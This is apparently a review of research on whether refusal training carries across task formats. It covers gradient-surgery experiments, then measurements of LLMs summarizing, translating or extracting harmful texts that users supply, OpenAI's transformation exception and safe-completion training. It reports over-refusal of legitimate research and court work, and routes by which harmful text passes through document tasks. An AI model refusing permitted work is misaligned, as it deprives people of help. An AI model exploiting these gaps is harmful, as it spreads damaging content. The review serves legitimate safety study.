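When Yang and colleagues compared good and bad sets of loss weights on Cityscapes, the cosine between the tasks' gradients did not distinguish them. Good weights were associated with gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. This test was limited, because weighting a loss changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. The cosine could still be useful for deciding which tasks to combine. Wang and colleagues found that related languages have more similar gradients, which suggests that the cosine carries some information about how tasks are related.

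### PCGrad's early results

PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of task gradients, looked very successful at first. Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they divided into 20 classification tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad classified 71% of the images correctly, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. Adding PCGrad to a routing network, which sends different tasks through different parts of the model, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On NYUv2, adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task network gave the best result on 8 of 9 measures.

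The largest gains came in reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. A model trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50. An ordinary model shared between the tasks learned fewer than half in either set. Separate models for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more training samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

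Yu and colleagues also tried keeping only the direction of PCGrad's step, or only its length. Both versions did worse than the full method, and the one that kept only the length did much worse. Yu and colleagues concluded that changing the gradients' direction matters and that rescaling them is not enough.

On CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict for each, PCGrad had an average error of 8.69%, against 8.95% for the rival method from Sener and Koltun. The comparison did not include training on a plain sum of the losses, so it does not show that gradient surgery was needed.

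### The weighted sum catches up

In 2022, two groups asked how well the plain approach would do if tuned properly. Kurin and colleagues gave every task a weight of one and added standard techniques from single-task training. These included weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also used held-out data to choose when to stop training. They tuned PCGrad, MGDA and several other specialized methods in the same way.

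On CelebA, Cityscapes and a set of overlapping handwritten digits, none of the specialized methods consistently beat simply summing the task losses. The same was true on Meta-World once the researchers stored more past experience for training and put the rewards on a common scale. They believe the simple sum did badly in the PCGrad paper because the rewards had not been rescaled.

Training with the plain sum was also much faster. On CelebA, with its 40 tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and a third method each took more than a week. The slowdown depends on the model and the number of tasks, and on Cityscapes PCGrad took only about 30% longer.

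Kurin and colleagues explained the specialized methods as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. To test this, they repeated the CelebA experiment without weight decay or dropout. The model trained on the plain sum of the task losses began to overfit sooner than the models trained with specialized methods, but it did equally well if they stopped training earlier. Its training loss also came close to the minimum on every task. If conflicting gradients had been preventing the network from learning some of the tasks, the training losses on those tasks should have stayed high.

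Another experiment by Kurin and colleagues counts more directly against the conflict theory. GradDrop randomly deletes gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. Their version deletes entries regardless of sign, and it closely matched the original on CelebA.

Xin and colleagues examined the whole range of compromises that a weighted sum can reach. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, and deliberately kept the models small so that the languages would compete. They trained 54 models for each pair of languages, one for each combination of nine data mixtures (10% to 90% English-to-French examples) and six learning rates (step sizes). They then plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other and drew a curve through the best results.

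For French with Chinese and French with German, PCGrad, MGDA and the other specialized methods all gave results on this curve, so some fixed mixture could match each one. The researchers then tracked the weights that PCGrad and three other methods effectively gave each task. In most runs these weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

The result was different when French, with about 41 million training examples, was paired with Romanian, which had only 610,000. On new text there was no trade-off, because one mixture of about 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages. The specialized methods settled on nearly equal weights and did clearly worse.

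Xin and colleagues attribute the earlier gains mostly to poor tuning of the baselines. Published error rates on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the plain approach and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In their own tests, the plain approach had an error rate of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%. The differences between laboratories were about ten times as large as the difference between the methods. Trying only three learning rates, as many studies do, caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better because the learning rates tried happened to suit it more than the baseline.

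They also tested another use for the extra computation. Calculating a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum of the task losses, ran at a similar speed to the slower figure and improved the whole range of trade-offs between tasks, which none of the specialized methods had done.

The two groups agree that surgery is unnecessary, but they disagree about why. Kurin and colleagues argue that equal weights are good enough with proper regularization. Xin and colleagues found that the weights matter a lot. On Cityscapes, most of their best models gave pixel labelling less than 20% of the total weight. They also doubt that the specialized methods regularize well, because those methods did worst on Romanian, where overfitting was the main danger. The results from Yang and colleagues support Xin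 and colleagues, at least on Cityscapes, where equal weights were clearly a poor choice.

### The cost of finding good weights

Defenders of the specialized methods can reply that tuning a weighted sum takes a lot of computation. A developer who trains 54 models to find a good mixture has not saved any, and Xin and colleagues themselves say their search requires a prohibitive amount. Adding tasks makes the search harder because there are more weights to choose. In theory, a weighted sum can also miss some compromises when the losses are not convex, though weighted sums still did well in these tests.

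AutoScale searches for good task weights within a single run. For the first fifth of training, it records each task's gradients and losses in blocks of 50 steps. After each block, it calculates which weights would have best met a chosen criterion, such as making the weighted gradients equally long. At the end of this phase, it averages the last ten sets of weights and uses that average for the rest of training. The most successful criterion overall was a low condition number, which is close to 1 when the weighted gradients are about equally long and at right angles to each other.

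Yang and colleagues compared this with other methods on Cityscapes, NYUv2 and NuScenes, a larger driving dataset. The table gives the average percentage drop in performance compared with training a separate model for each task. Negative numbers mean joint training helped.

| Method | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| PCGrad | 10.1 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
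| Best specialized method on each benchmark | −0.9 | −6.4 | 0.6 |
| AutoScale, low condition number | 0.0 | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| Best of 20 searched sets of weights | −1.4 | −6.7 | −0.4 |

The searched weights come first on all three benchmarks, which supports the 2022 conclusion. But the best specialized method does far better than equal weights on Cityscapes and NYUv2, so a developer who can do only one run has some reason to use a specialized method. A different one did best on each benchmark, though, so it is hard to know which to choose. AutoScale came close to the searched weights each time without a search. One training run on NuScenes took 156 hours, so 20 runs in sequence would take 130 days.

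These results give little reason to use PCGrad. It did slightly better than equal weights on two benchmarks and worse on the third, and each step took two to three times as long on NuScenes.

### From ordinary tasks to refusals

None of these trials of gradient surgery used a large language model. The translation models in the 2022 study had between 120 and 187 million weights, and the other trials used image networks and simulated robots. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings in which the plain sum falls short, and Xin and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train refusals. The 2022 conclusion is a sensible starting assumption for fine-tuning a chat model, but these experiments do not establish that it holds there.

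The computational argument against gradient surgery may be even stronger for chat models. For a model with 7 billion weights, each of PCGrad's task gradients takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Searching for good task weights is also easier with only two tasks. A developer who mixes refusals into one customer's data has a single proportion to choose, and could try several in short runs before trying gradient surgery.

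If refusal transfers as ordinary skills do, adding refusals of translation and classification requests to the safety data should make a model more likely to refuse harmful summarization requests, even if it saw no refused summarization requests in training. More varied wording should also help. The gains would probably be uneven, with some formats adding almost nothing, as sentiment analysis did for FLAN. They would also depend on the share of refusals in the training mixture.

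Compliance also transfers to new formats. FLAN largely learned from its training tasks to do what an instruction asks, and it carried this over to types of task it had never seen. A model that learns to comply in a dozen formats and to refuse in only one could well comply when given a harmful text in a thirteenth.

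## Measurements of released models given the same harmful text in different tasks

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu and colleagues gave the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 the same harmful documents with eight different prompts to see which tasks the models would refuse.

### Eight prompts for the same documents

The researchers forced two models to produce the documents, starting from about 500 harmful requests. They dropped answers that were not in English or were too repetitive, which left 6,985 of 8,386. They also made smaller sets, such as the 1,000 most harmful and the 1,000 least harmful documents according to an automatic toxicity score. A separate set, called Beaver, holds the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers from a model that rarely refuses.

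Seven of the prompts came from FLAN's templates and were instructions to summarize the document, translate it into Chinese, answer a question about it, label its sentiment, predict the next sentence, restore its capital letters or assign it a topic such as business or sport. The eighth prompt was the document alone. A document counted as processed if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list.

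| Share processed (%) | 7B, Beaver | 13B, Beaver | 7B, all 6,985 | 13B, all 6,985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label sentiment | 34.9 | 43.1 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| Summarize | 34.4 | 45.9 | 26.0 | 28.5 |
| No instruction | 32.1 | 28.6 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Answer a question on the text | 30.4 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Restore capitals | 30.1 | 37.2 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Assign a topic | 22.7 | 33.0 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
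| Predict the next sentence | 19.2 | 28.9 | 8.7 | 15.6 |
| Translate | 7.7 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

The figures in the first column come directly from the paper, though one of its tables labels them as a different document set. The other columns are calculated from percentage changes that the paper reports for a later experiment. Those changes also confirm that the first column is for Beaver.

Translation has the lowest rate in every column, and summarization has the highest in all but one. The larger model processed more Beaver documents than the smaller one in six of the eight conditions. Even in the most permissive task, both models refused more than half of the documents.

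The row without an instruction helps explain the gap between summarizing and translating. On Beaver, Llama-2-7B accepted about a third of the documents when they came without an instruction. Asking for a summary barely changed that rate, while asking for a translation cut it by three quarters. On the full set, the model accepted only 11.6% of the documents without an instruction, and asking for a summary more than doubled the rate. So the gap on Beaver arises because translation requests add refusals, while the gap on the full set arises mostly because summary requests remove them.

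Llama-2-7B also complied more often when the document was less harmful. It summarized 17.4% of the most harmful documents and 39.0% of the least harmful ones, and it translated 2.3% and 19.0% of them, respectively.

Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, and it is especially risky for translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that was asked to translate harmful content into Swahili and refused in Swahili, so an English phrase detector missed the refusal. If Llama-2 sometimes refused in Chinese, the method of Fu and colleagues would have counted those refusals as translations. The true translation rate would then be even lower, so this error cannot explain why translation came last. A language model used as the judge can also make mistakes. In an Amharic pilot described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, a model that checked whether translations kept their harmful meaning wrongly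 rejected 29 of 30.

Fu and colleagues checked that the models had really done the tasks by scoring the harmfulness of the responses with a classifier and reading some of them. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capitals were the most harmful. Sentiment labels were the least harmful, as expected, since a label repeats nothing from the document. Oddly, the harmfulness of the output did not predict refusal. The models restored capitals far more readily than they translated, even though restoring capitals reproduces the entire document.

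Three other open models, Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B, processed nearly all of the harmful documents in every task. The researchers left them out for that reason, since a comparison between tasks is informative only for a model that refuses fairly often. The main results therefore cover only one family of models from 2023.

### Newer models and a different order

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. An uncensored model wrote the 1,357 harmful texts, which average 311 tokens and cover ten categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The researchers combined each text with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, and used OpenAI's Moderation tool to decide whether the output was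 harmful.

| Task | Share of outputs judged harmful, average of nine models | Qwen3 (30B) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Summarization | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Explanation | 35.2% | 77.2% |
| Story writing | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Polishing | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Extension | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Dissemination | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Writing in the same style | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Writing on the same topic | 7.1% | 0.4% |

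Given harmful documents across all nine tasks, Gemini-3-Pro produced harmful output 38.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 35.5%. The rate was 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, 8.7% for Llama-2-7B and 4.3% for Llama-3-8B. Newer models did not consistently have lower rates than older ones.

Translation was the safest task in the earlier study but the least safe in this one. Much of the difference could come from the scoring, since Fu and colleagues counted refusals, while Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs. A faithful translation of a hateful text is hateful, but a summary can describe the text as hateful without repeating any of it. Such a summary would count as harmless even though the model did not refuse, so the 40.0% for summarization doesn't mean that models refused the other 60%. The Moderation tool also agreed with human annotators on only about 81% of a sample of responses.

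The studies also used different models, and the order of tasks may depend on the model. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' experiments with Swiss court rulings, which did count refusals, GPT-OSS-20B refused to summarize about twice as often as it refused to translate, the reverse of Llama-2's order. The three studies give different orders, so there is no good reason to single out summarization, or any other task, as the one where language models in general are most vulnerable.

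A smaller experiment by Chu and colleagues tests the effect of relying on the user's text more directly. They gave six models 94 hateful texts and asked them to write posts about a fictional character. One version of the prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, and the other also allowed it to use its own knowledge. Restricting the models to the supplied text raised the share of harmful posts by 31.9 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 23.4 for Vicuna. Llama-2 and Llama-3 wrote no harmful posts in either version. Chu and colleagues suggest that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than a user's text. A simpler possible explanation is that a model allowed to use its own knowledge dilutes the harmful text with harmless material.

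As of December 2026, there is little evidence on frontier models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro both date from late 2025, and the study did not include any Claude model. There seem to be no published measurements of this kind for their successors. Larger audits exist, but they measure other things. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open models and compared model families, benchmarks and demographic groups. Their results are still a reason not to generalize from Llama. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts and complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. These tendencies were fairly stable across generations of the same model family.

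### Document length and the training data

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that refusal training covers mainly questions. If so, models should also refuse long harmful documents less often than short ones, because questions are short while instruction tuning often uses long documents.

To test this, they took three sets of 1,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails: the longest, the shortest and a random sample. In most tasks, the models processed the longest answers most often. The exceptions were restoring capitals and predicting the next sentence, two tasks that the researchers think may be rare in instruction tuning.

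The long and short answers probably differed in more than length, though. Chu and colleagues kept the content constant by repeating the same hateful passage of about 100 tokens and asking for a translation. As the input approached the maximum length, harmful-output rates rose by up to 7.8 percentage points for Llama-2 and 21.1 for Llama-3, but length made little difference for Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The length effect may therefore be partly specific to Llama models. However, a passage repeated many times is unusual input, and some models responded by asking the user to stop repeating it.

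Diluting the harmful text with harmless text had a larger effect. The researchers kept the input at about 1,000 tokens and varied the share that was harmful. When that share fell from 100% to 10%, the rate of harmful translations rose by 48.9 points for Gemma, 34.4 for Llama-2, 32.2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 28.9 for Llama-3. If the longest BeaverTails answers also contain more harmless filler, dilution could explain some of the length effect that Fu and colleagues observed. Dilution would also matter in practice, since a report or a court ruling may be harmful in only a few paragraphs.

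There is some direct evidence that refusal data include few document tasks. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and found none that resembled a translation task. The full dataset could still contain a few, but they probably make up less than 1% of it. This is consistent with the review by Röttger and colleagues, who found that most safety datasets consist of chat-style questions.

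Still, the hypothesis explains why there are gaps better than it explains their order. Translation and summarization are both common in instruction tuning, and public refusal data contain little of either. Yet when asked, Llama-2-7B summarized Beaver documents more than four times as often as it translated them. Its refusal training may have included some translation requests, or refusals learned from questions may transfer better to translation than to summarization for some other reason. Meta has not published that training data, so the measurements alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

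### Answering safely and judging safety

Refusing to classify a text is often the wrong response, even when the text is very harmful, because a moderator needs the label. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested whether models that answer harmful requests safely can also recognize a harmful answer. They collected 1,442 harmful requests and gave them to 13 models in several forms. In one, the model received the request directly. In another, it was told to put harmlessness first and had to choose the better of two answers, a harmful one and a refusal. In a third, it had to label a single answer safe or unsafe.

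Every form starts from the same requests, so the subject matter stays constant. The failure rate is the share of harmful answers in the direct form, and the share of wrong or missing judgments in the other two.

| Failure rate (%) | Direct request | Choose an answer | Label an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 4.30 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 6.45 | 15.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 20.53 | 10.64 |
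| Mistral-7B | 2.70 | 15.39 | 40.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.42 | 31.62 | 32.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.28 | 56.24 | 26.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.08 | 66.08 | 42.96 |

All 13 models did worse at judging than at answering. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B failed at judging more often than the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two answers, although they almost never answered the harmful requests.

Mou and colleagues describe this as poor generalization of safety training, but their test also counts refusing to choose as a failure, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that refusals failed to transfer. For Llama-2-13B, such non-answers make up 13.87 of the 31.62 points, so part of its poor score comes from refusing too much. The smaller Llama-2-7B mostly picked the wrong answer, which accounts for 52.64 of its 56.24 points.

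Some of the failures reflect difficulty with the format. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama-3-8B's failure rate from 66.08% to 23.44% for choosing and from 42.96% to 15.57% for labelling, so the model could evidently recognize much of the harm once it understood the task. But with the same examples, GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate for choosing rose from 6.45% to 24.69%. Asking models to reason before choosing also tended to raise the failure rate, from 4.30% to 13.87% for Claude 3 Haiku.

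Chu and colleagues also had six models check whether each of the 94 hateful texts was safe before translating it. With this check, the share of harmful translations by GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models ended below 5%. The researchers conclude that models can tell harmful content from harmless content but do not always use this ability during a task.

The test does not fully support that conclusion, because all 94 texts were harmful and a model that labelled every text unsafe would have got a perfect score. Telling a model to check for safety also suggests that the user would welcome a refusal. In *SG-Bench*, half of the answers to be labelled were harmless, so a model that labelled them all harmful would have been wrong half the time. Repeating the safety check with harmless documents would show how much of the improvement is over-refusal.

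### Extraction

Extraction is among the most common uses of language models in business and research, but hardly anyone has measured refusals in extraction tasks. Maskey and colleagues made the closest comparison when they put sensitive or harmful-looking texts into twelve kinds of task and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Refused (%) | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into Hindi | 36.7 | 49 |
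| Label sentiment | 27.7 | 47 |
| List keywords | 24.0 | 645 |
| Label each word's part of speech | 1.6 | 186 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.5 | 186 |
| Answer a question on a retrieved text | 0.0 | 30 |

The model refused about a quarter of the time when asked to list keywords, a simple form of extraction. But it almost never refused to label parts of speech, even though that output repeats every word of the text. As with the restored capitals in the Llama-2 experiment, the amount of harmful text in the output does not predict refusal. Refusals may be more likely when the model has to work with the meaning of a text. The question-answering result does not fit this idea, but it rests on only 30 prompts, which had their own texts. The number of prompts also varies so much between tasks that differences of a few points mean little.

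Two practical projects had very different refusal rates. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, usually because the survivors' descriptions were too graphic, although the prompts explained that the work was research. Offensive words in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker did not use them as insults. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used a model to copy out the statements of fact from criminal-court opinions. The model succeeded in 98.75% of 400 cases. The other five failed because the text was too long or because it triggered a content filter in the provider's interface, which is separate from the model's own refusals.

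Neither project tested the same texts in another task, so the difference between 44% and about 1% may reflect the material, the models or the prompts as much as the task. No controlled comparison seems to exist for extracting names, quantities or structured fields from harmful documents. This omission is significant because a list of materials and amounts could be the most useful part of a dangerous manual.

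### What a low refusal rate leaves open

When a model readily summarizes harmful documents, the measured rate alone is not enough to determine why. Refusal training on questions may have failed to transfer to summaries, or the model may have had little refusal training on that subject in any format. The developer may also have decided that the model should process what users supply, and trained it to do so.

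Asking the model the corresponding questions helps assess the second possibility. If the model refuses a question about a subject but summarizes a document that answers it, refusal training has covered the subject. The full set of Fu and colleagues comes close to this design, because its documents answer requests that safety-trained models normally refuse. The Beaver set does not, and neither do the texts of Chu and colleagues, since an uncensored model wrote them and the researchers report no test of the original questions.

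Measuring a model's outputs cannot rule out that its developer deliberately chose the behavior. Chu and colleagues interpret GPT-5.2's higher rate of harmful outputs, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's, as a sign that safety has not improved with newer versions. OpenAI may have become less careful about documents, or it may have decided that translating a violent text for someone who already has it does little harm. Graphic violence, the category with the most harmful outputs in the study, also appears in news reports, novels and court files. A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous. Llama-2 may refuse translations because refusals transferred well from questions, because Meta trained it on refused translations, or because it refuses too much in general. Distinguishing between these explanations requires either the developer's rules and training data or an experiment that controls what the model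 learned to refuse.

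## What developers' rules ask when the user supplies the harmful text

Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse to summarize a crime manual or translate a hateful sentence. OpenAI has had a written rule since at least February 2025 that its models should carry out most such requests, so a study can count a response as a failure even though the developer intended it.

### Two views of the same output

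The case for refusing is that the model's output can itself do harm. A French translation of a hateful leaflet can reach people who could not read the original, and a short summary of a crime manual can save a burglar the work of finding the useful parts. A blanket exemption for pasted text would also be easy to exploit. A malicious user could have an uncensored model write a harmful document, as Chu and colleagues did, and then ask a more capable model to polish it.

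The argument for processing harmful text is that the user already has it, so a refusal prevents little harm, while the people who need the output lose a lot. A victim may want to translate a threat before going to the police. The Swiss courts and the researchers interviewing survivors of firearm violence had equally good reasons, and models refused many of their requests. Moderators have to read hateful posts to remove them, and a model that refuses to process those posts cannot help interpret them in context. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment to the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists the need for such interpretation among the persistent problems of moderation.

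Which side has the better argument depends on the task, because tasks differ in uplift, meaning how much they help a person do harm. A sentiment label provides almost none. A translation provides none to someone who reads both languages, but it may provide a great deal to someone who cannot read the original. A summary adds no facts but can organize them, which helps more with a 300-page manual than with a single page. Extraction can provide even more uplift, for example by producing a list of materials and amounts.

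### OpenAI's exception for text the user supplies

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes restricted content, such as sensitive personal data and detailed instructions for dangerous acts, from sensitive content, such as erotica and gore. The rules on hateful and extremist material are listed under sensitive content. The model should normally not produce restricted content, and should produce sensitive content only in suitable contexts.

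Both groups have an exception for "limited requests to transform or analyze content that the user has directly provided." It covers translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. One of OpenAI's two examples is an extraction task, in which a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. Refusing this request would violate the rules, although the model should not look up private phone numbers itself. The exception has never covered everything. Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, that the spec forbids even transformations of sexual content involving minors.

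OpenAI's main reason is that when a user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal." It adds that many simpler tools can translate, format or check spelling, and that moderators and annotators have legitimate uses for the output. But a user who has a text may not be able to use it, for example if they cannot read the language. OpenAI also leaves summarizing out of its argument about simpler tools, probably because deciding what matters in a long document takes more skill.

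The limits of the exception matter more for a crime manual than for a hateful sentence. The model may use only material from the user's own text, so it should not fill in a missing step, refine a dangerous detail or correct instructions meant for an illegal act. It also should not fetch the text when given only a link or a title. OpenAI's other rules still apply, including one against helping anyone who states an illegal purpose, even with information the model would otherwise give. The model should not ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. It should therefore summarize the manual if the user gives no purpose, but decline if the user mentions a planned burglary.

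Careful graders could disagree about whether the rules allow some summaries. Turning a rambling manual into an ordered list of steps adds no facts, but it makes the instructions clearer, and the model is not supposed to clarify instructions intended for harm.

OpenAI also relies partly on safeguards outside the model, such as blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge a request. A low refusal rate for the model alone therefore does not measure how well the whole service prevents misuse.

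OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 describe changes on teenagers, false premises and other matters, but do not mention the transformation rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The general approach has therefore probably survived, even if the wording of individual rules has changed.

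Other developers may reach different answers. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. It would probably be harder to derive one correct response per test item from a document like the constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. A study comparing models from several developers may need a separate set of correct answers for each developer, much as *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own developers' rules.

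### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI described a broader change in its safety training. It had trained earlier models, up to the reasoning model o3, to either answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that resembled an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one.

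The replacement, safe completion, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy. The supervised examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well a response follows the policy (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

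r = h × s.

The model gets little reward for a bare refusal and none for clearly unsafe help. To illustrate with invented scores, complete instructions for a weapon might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal with useful safe alternatives might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action," rather than whether the user seemed to be asking for advice on wrongdoing. A user who states a clear intent to do harm still gets a refusal.

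In the controlled comparison of paired models, safe completion made responses to ambiguous prompts safer and kept safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

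GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the difference. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

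In the controlled pair, safe completion raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on a scale of 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model that refuses and adds safety advice scores higher by definition. The safety gain on ambiguous prompts does not have this problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* breaks its main results down by intent and type of harm but not by task format, so those results don't show whether safe completion works equally well for summaries and questions.

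Applied strictly, a standard based only on the output would also conflict with OpenAI's exception. A faithful translation of a drug recipe contains the same instructions as a recipe the model writes itself, but only the translation can be allowed. For content-transformation tasks, a grader has to compare the output with the text the user already had. This is feasible in safe-completion training because both graders see the prompt as well as the response.

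### Later tests of safe completion

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their help to the user's apparent intent. Each of its 115 sets of prompts has a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses from 20 models. A response scored zero if it was unsafe and otherwise got its helpfulness score, from 0 to 1. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. No model could be expected to average 1, because there is often little safe help to give on a malicious request. GPT-5.4 had also generated the prompts, which may have affected its result.

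Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Responses that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. A summary of a dangerous manual is also a general account of a risky topic, so leaving out detail may not make it harmless. The comparison is imperfect, because the models in the benchmark could add their own knowledge, while a faithful summary contains only what the user supplied.

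One of the six task types in *OpenSafeIntent* is transformation, which covers labelling, summarizing, translating, extracting and redacting. The category is useful for comparison with other task types, such as planning, but it is too broad to separate translation from sentiment labelling. The 115 sets are also spread across seven areas of harm and six task types, an average of fewer than three sets per combination.

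*ALTSTEER* (2026) is a more conservative alternative to safe completion. It still separates requests to answer from requests to refuse, but is designed to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive. For a document task, this could mean declining to translate a recruitment leaflet but describing what kind of text it is. That might be enough for a moderator, but a court would still need the translation.

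### What transfer should mean

If uplift differs between tasks, a model that has learned correctly from refused questions should apply the same standard in every format, and so refuse at different rates. Suppose that for 100 harmful texts, the standard requires refusal of all the corresponding questions, 20 of the summaries and none of the sentiment labels. A model with refusal rates of 100%, 20% and 0% could be following the standard perfectly. But a model that instead refuses 20 of the other 80 summaries has the same rates and makes 40 errors, because it writes 20 summaries it should have refused and refuses 20 it should have written.

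Refusal rates alone can still show how far refusals carry over from questions to summaries. Experimenters need a standard of correct behavior only if they count the model's completed summaries as failures.

The table applies both views to the manual on breaking into buildings. The middle column follows the October 2025 rules, and the last column follows Fu and colleagues, who treated any processing of harmful text as a failure.

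| Request | OpenAI's 2025 rules | Any processing is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to break in, with no text supplied | Refuse | Refuse |
| Label the manual's sentiment | Comply | Refuse |
| Translate it | Comply | Refuse |
| Summarize it | Comply | Refuse |
| List the tools it mentions | Comply | Refuse |
| Fill in a missing step | Refuse | Refuse |
| Summarize it for a planned burglary | Refuse | Refuse |
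| Summarize a manual found through a link | Refuse | Refuse |

A study could give each item both labels and report the items where the labels agree separately from the rest. Failures on those items are errors under both labels, so they are the best evidence that a refusal should have transferred and did not. For the other items, the study can report how often the model complies without calling compliance safe or unsafe.

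The agreed rows also have a drawback, because a model might refuse to summarize a manual for a planned burglary just because the prompt mentions a burglary. To check this, the researcher could test the same stated purpose with a harmless document, such as a guide to locking up a house, and test the same manual with no stated purpose. Comparing the responses would show how much of the refusal depends on the purpose, the document or the combination.

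Each item should also record who supplied the text, whether the user can read the original, and what the output adds: nothing, better organization, availability in another language, or new detail. Graders need more than two categories for responses because safe completion produces partial answers. For example, a summary that describes a manual's subject but omits its instructions is neither a refusal nor full compliance, but a grader who only checked for refusal phrases would count it as compliance.

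## Training experiments: refusals taught in one format and tested in others

Tests of released models cannot show whether refusals failed to transfer or the developer never taught them. Researchers can find out by training a model on refusals they choose in one format and testing it in others. The main experiments date from 2023 to 2025 and used small or older models. The earliest changed the format very slightly, from a question to an instruction.

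### From questions to instructions

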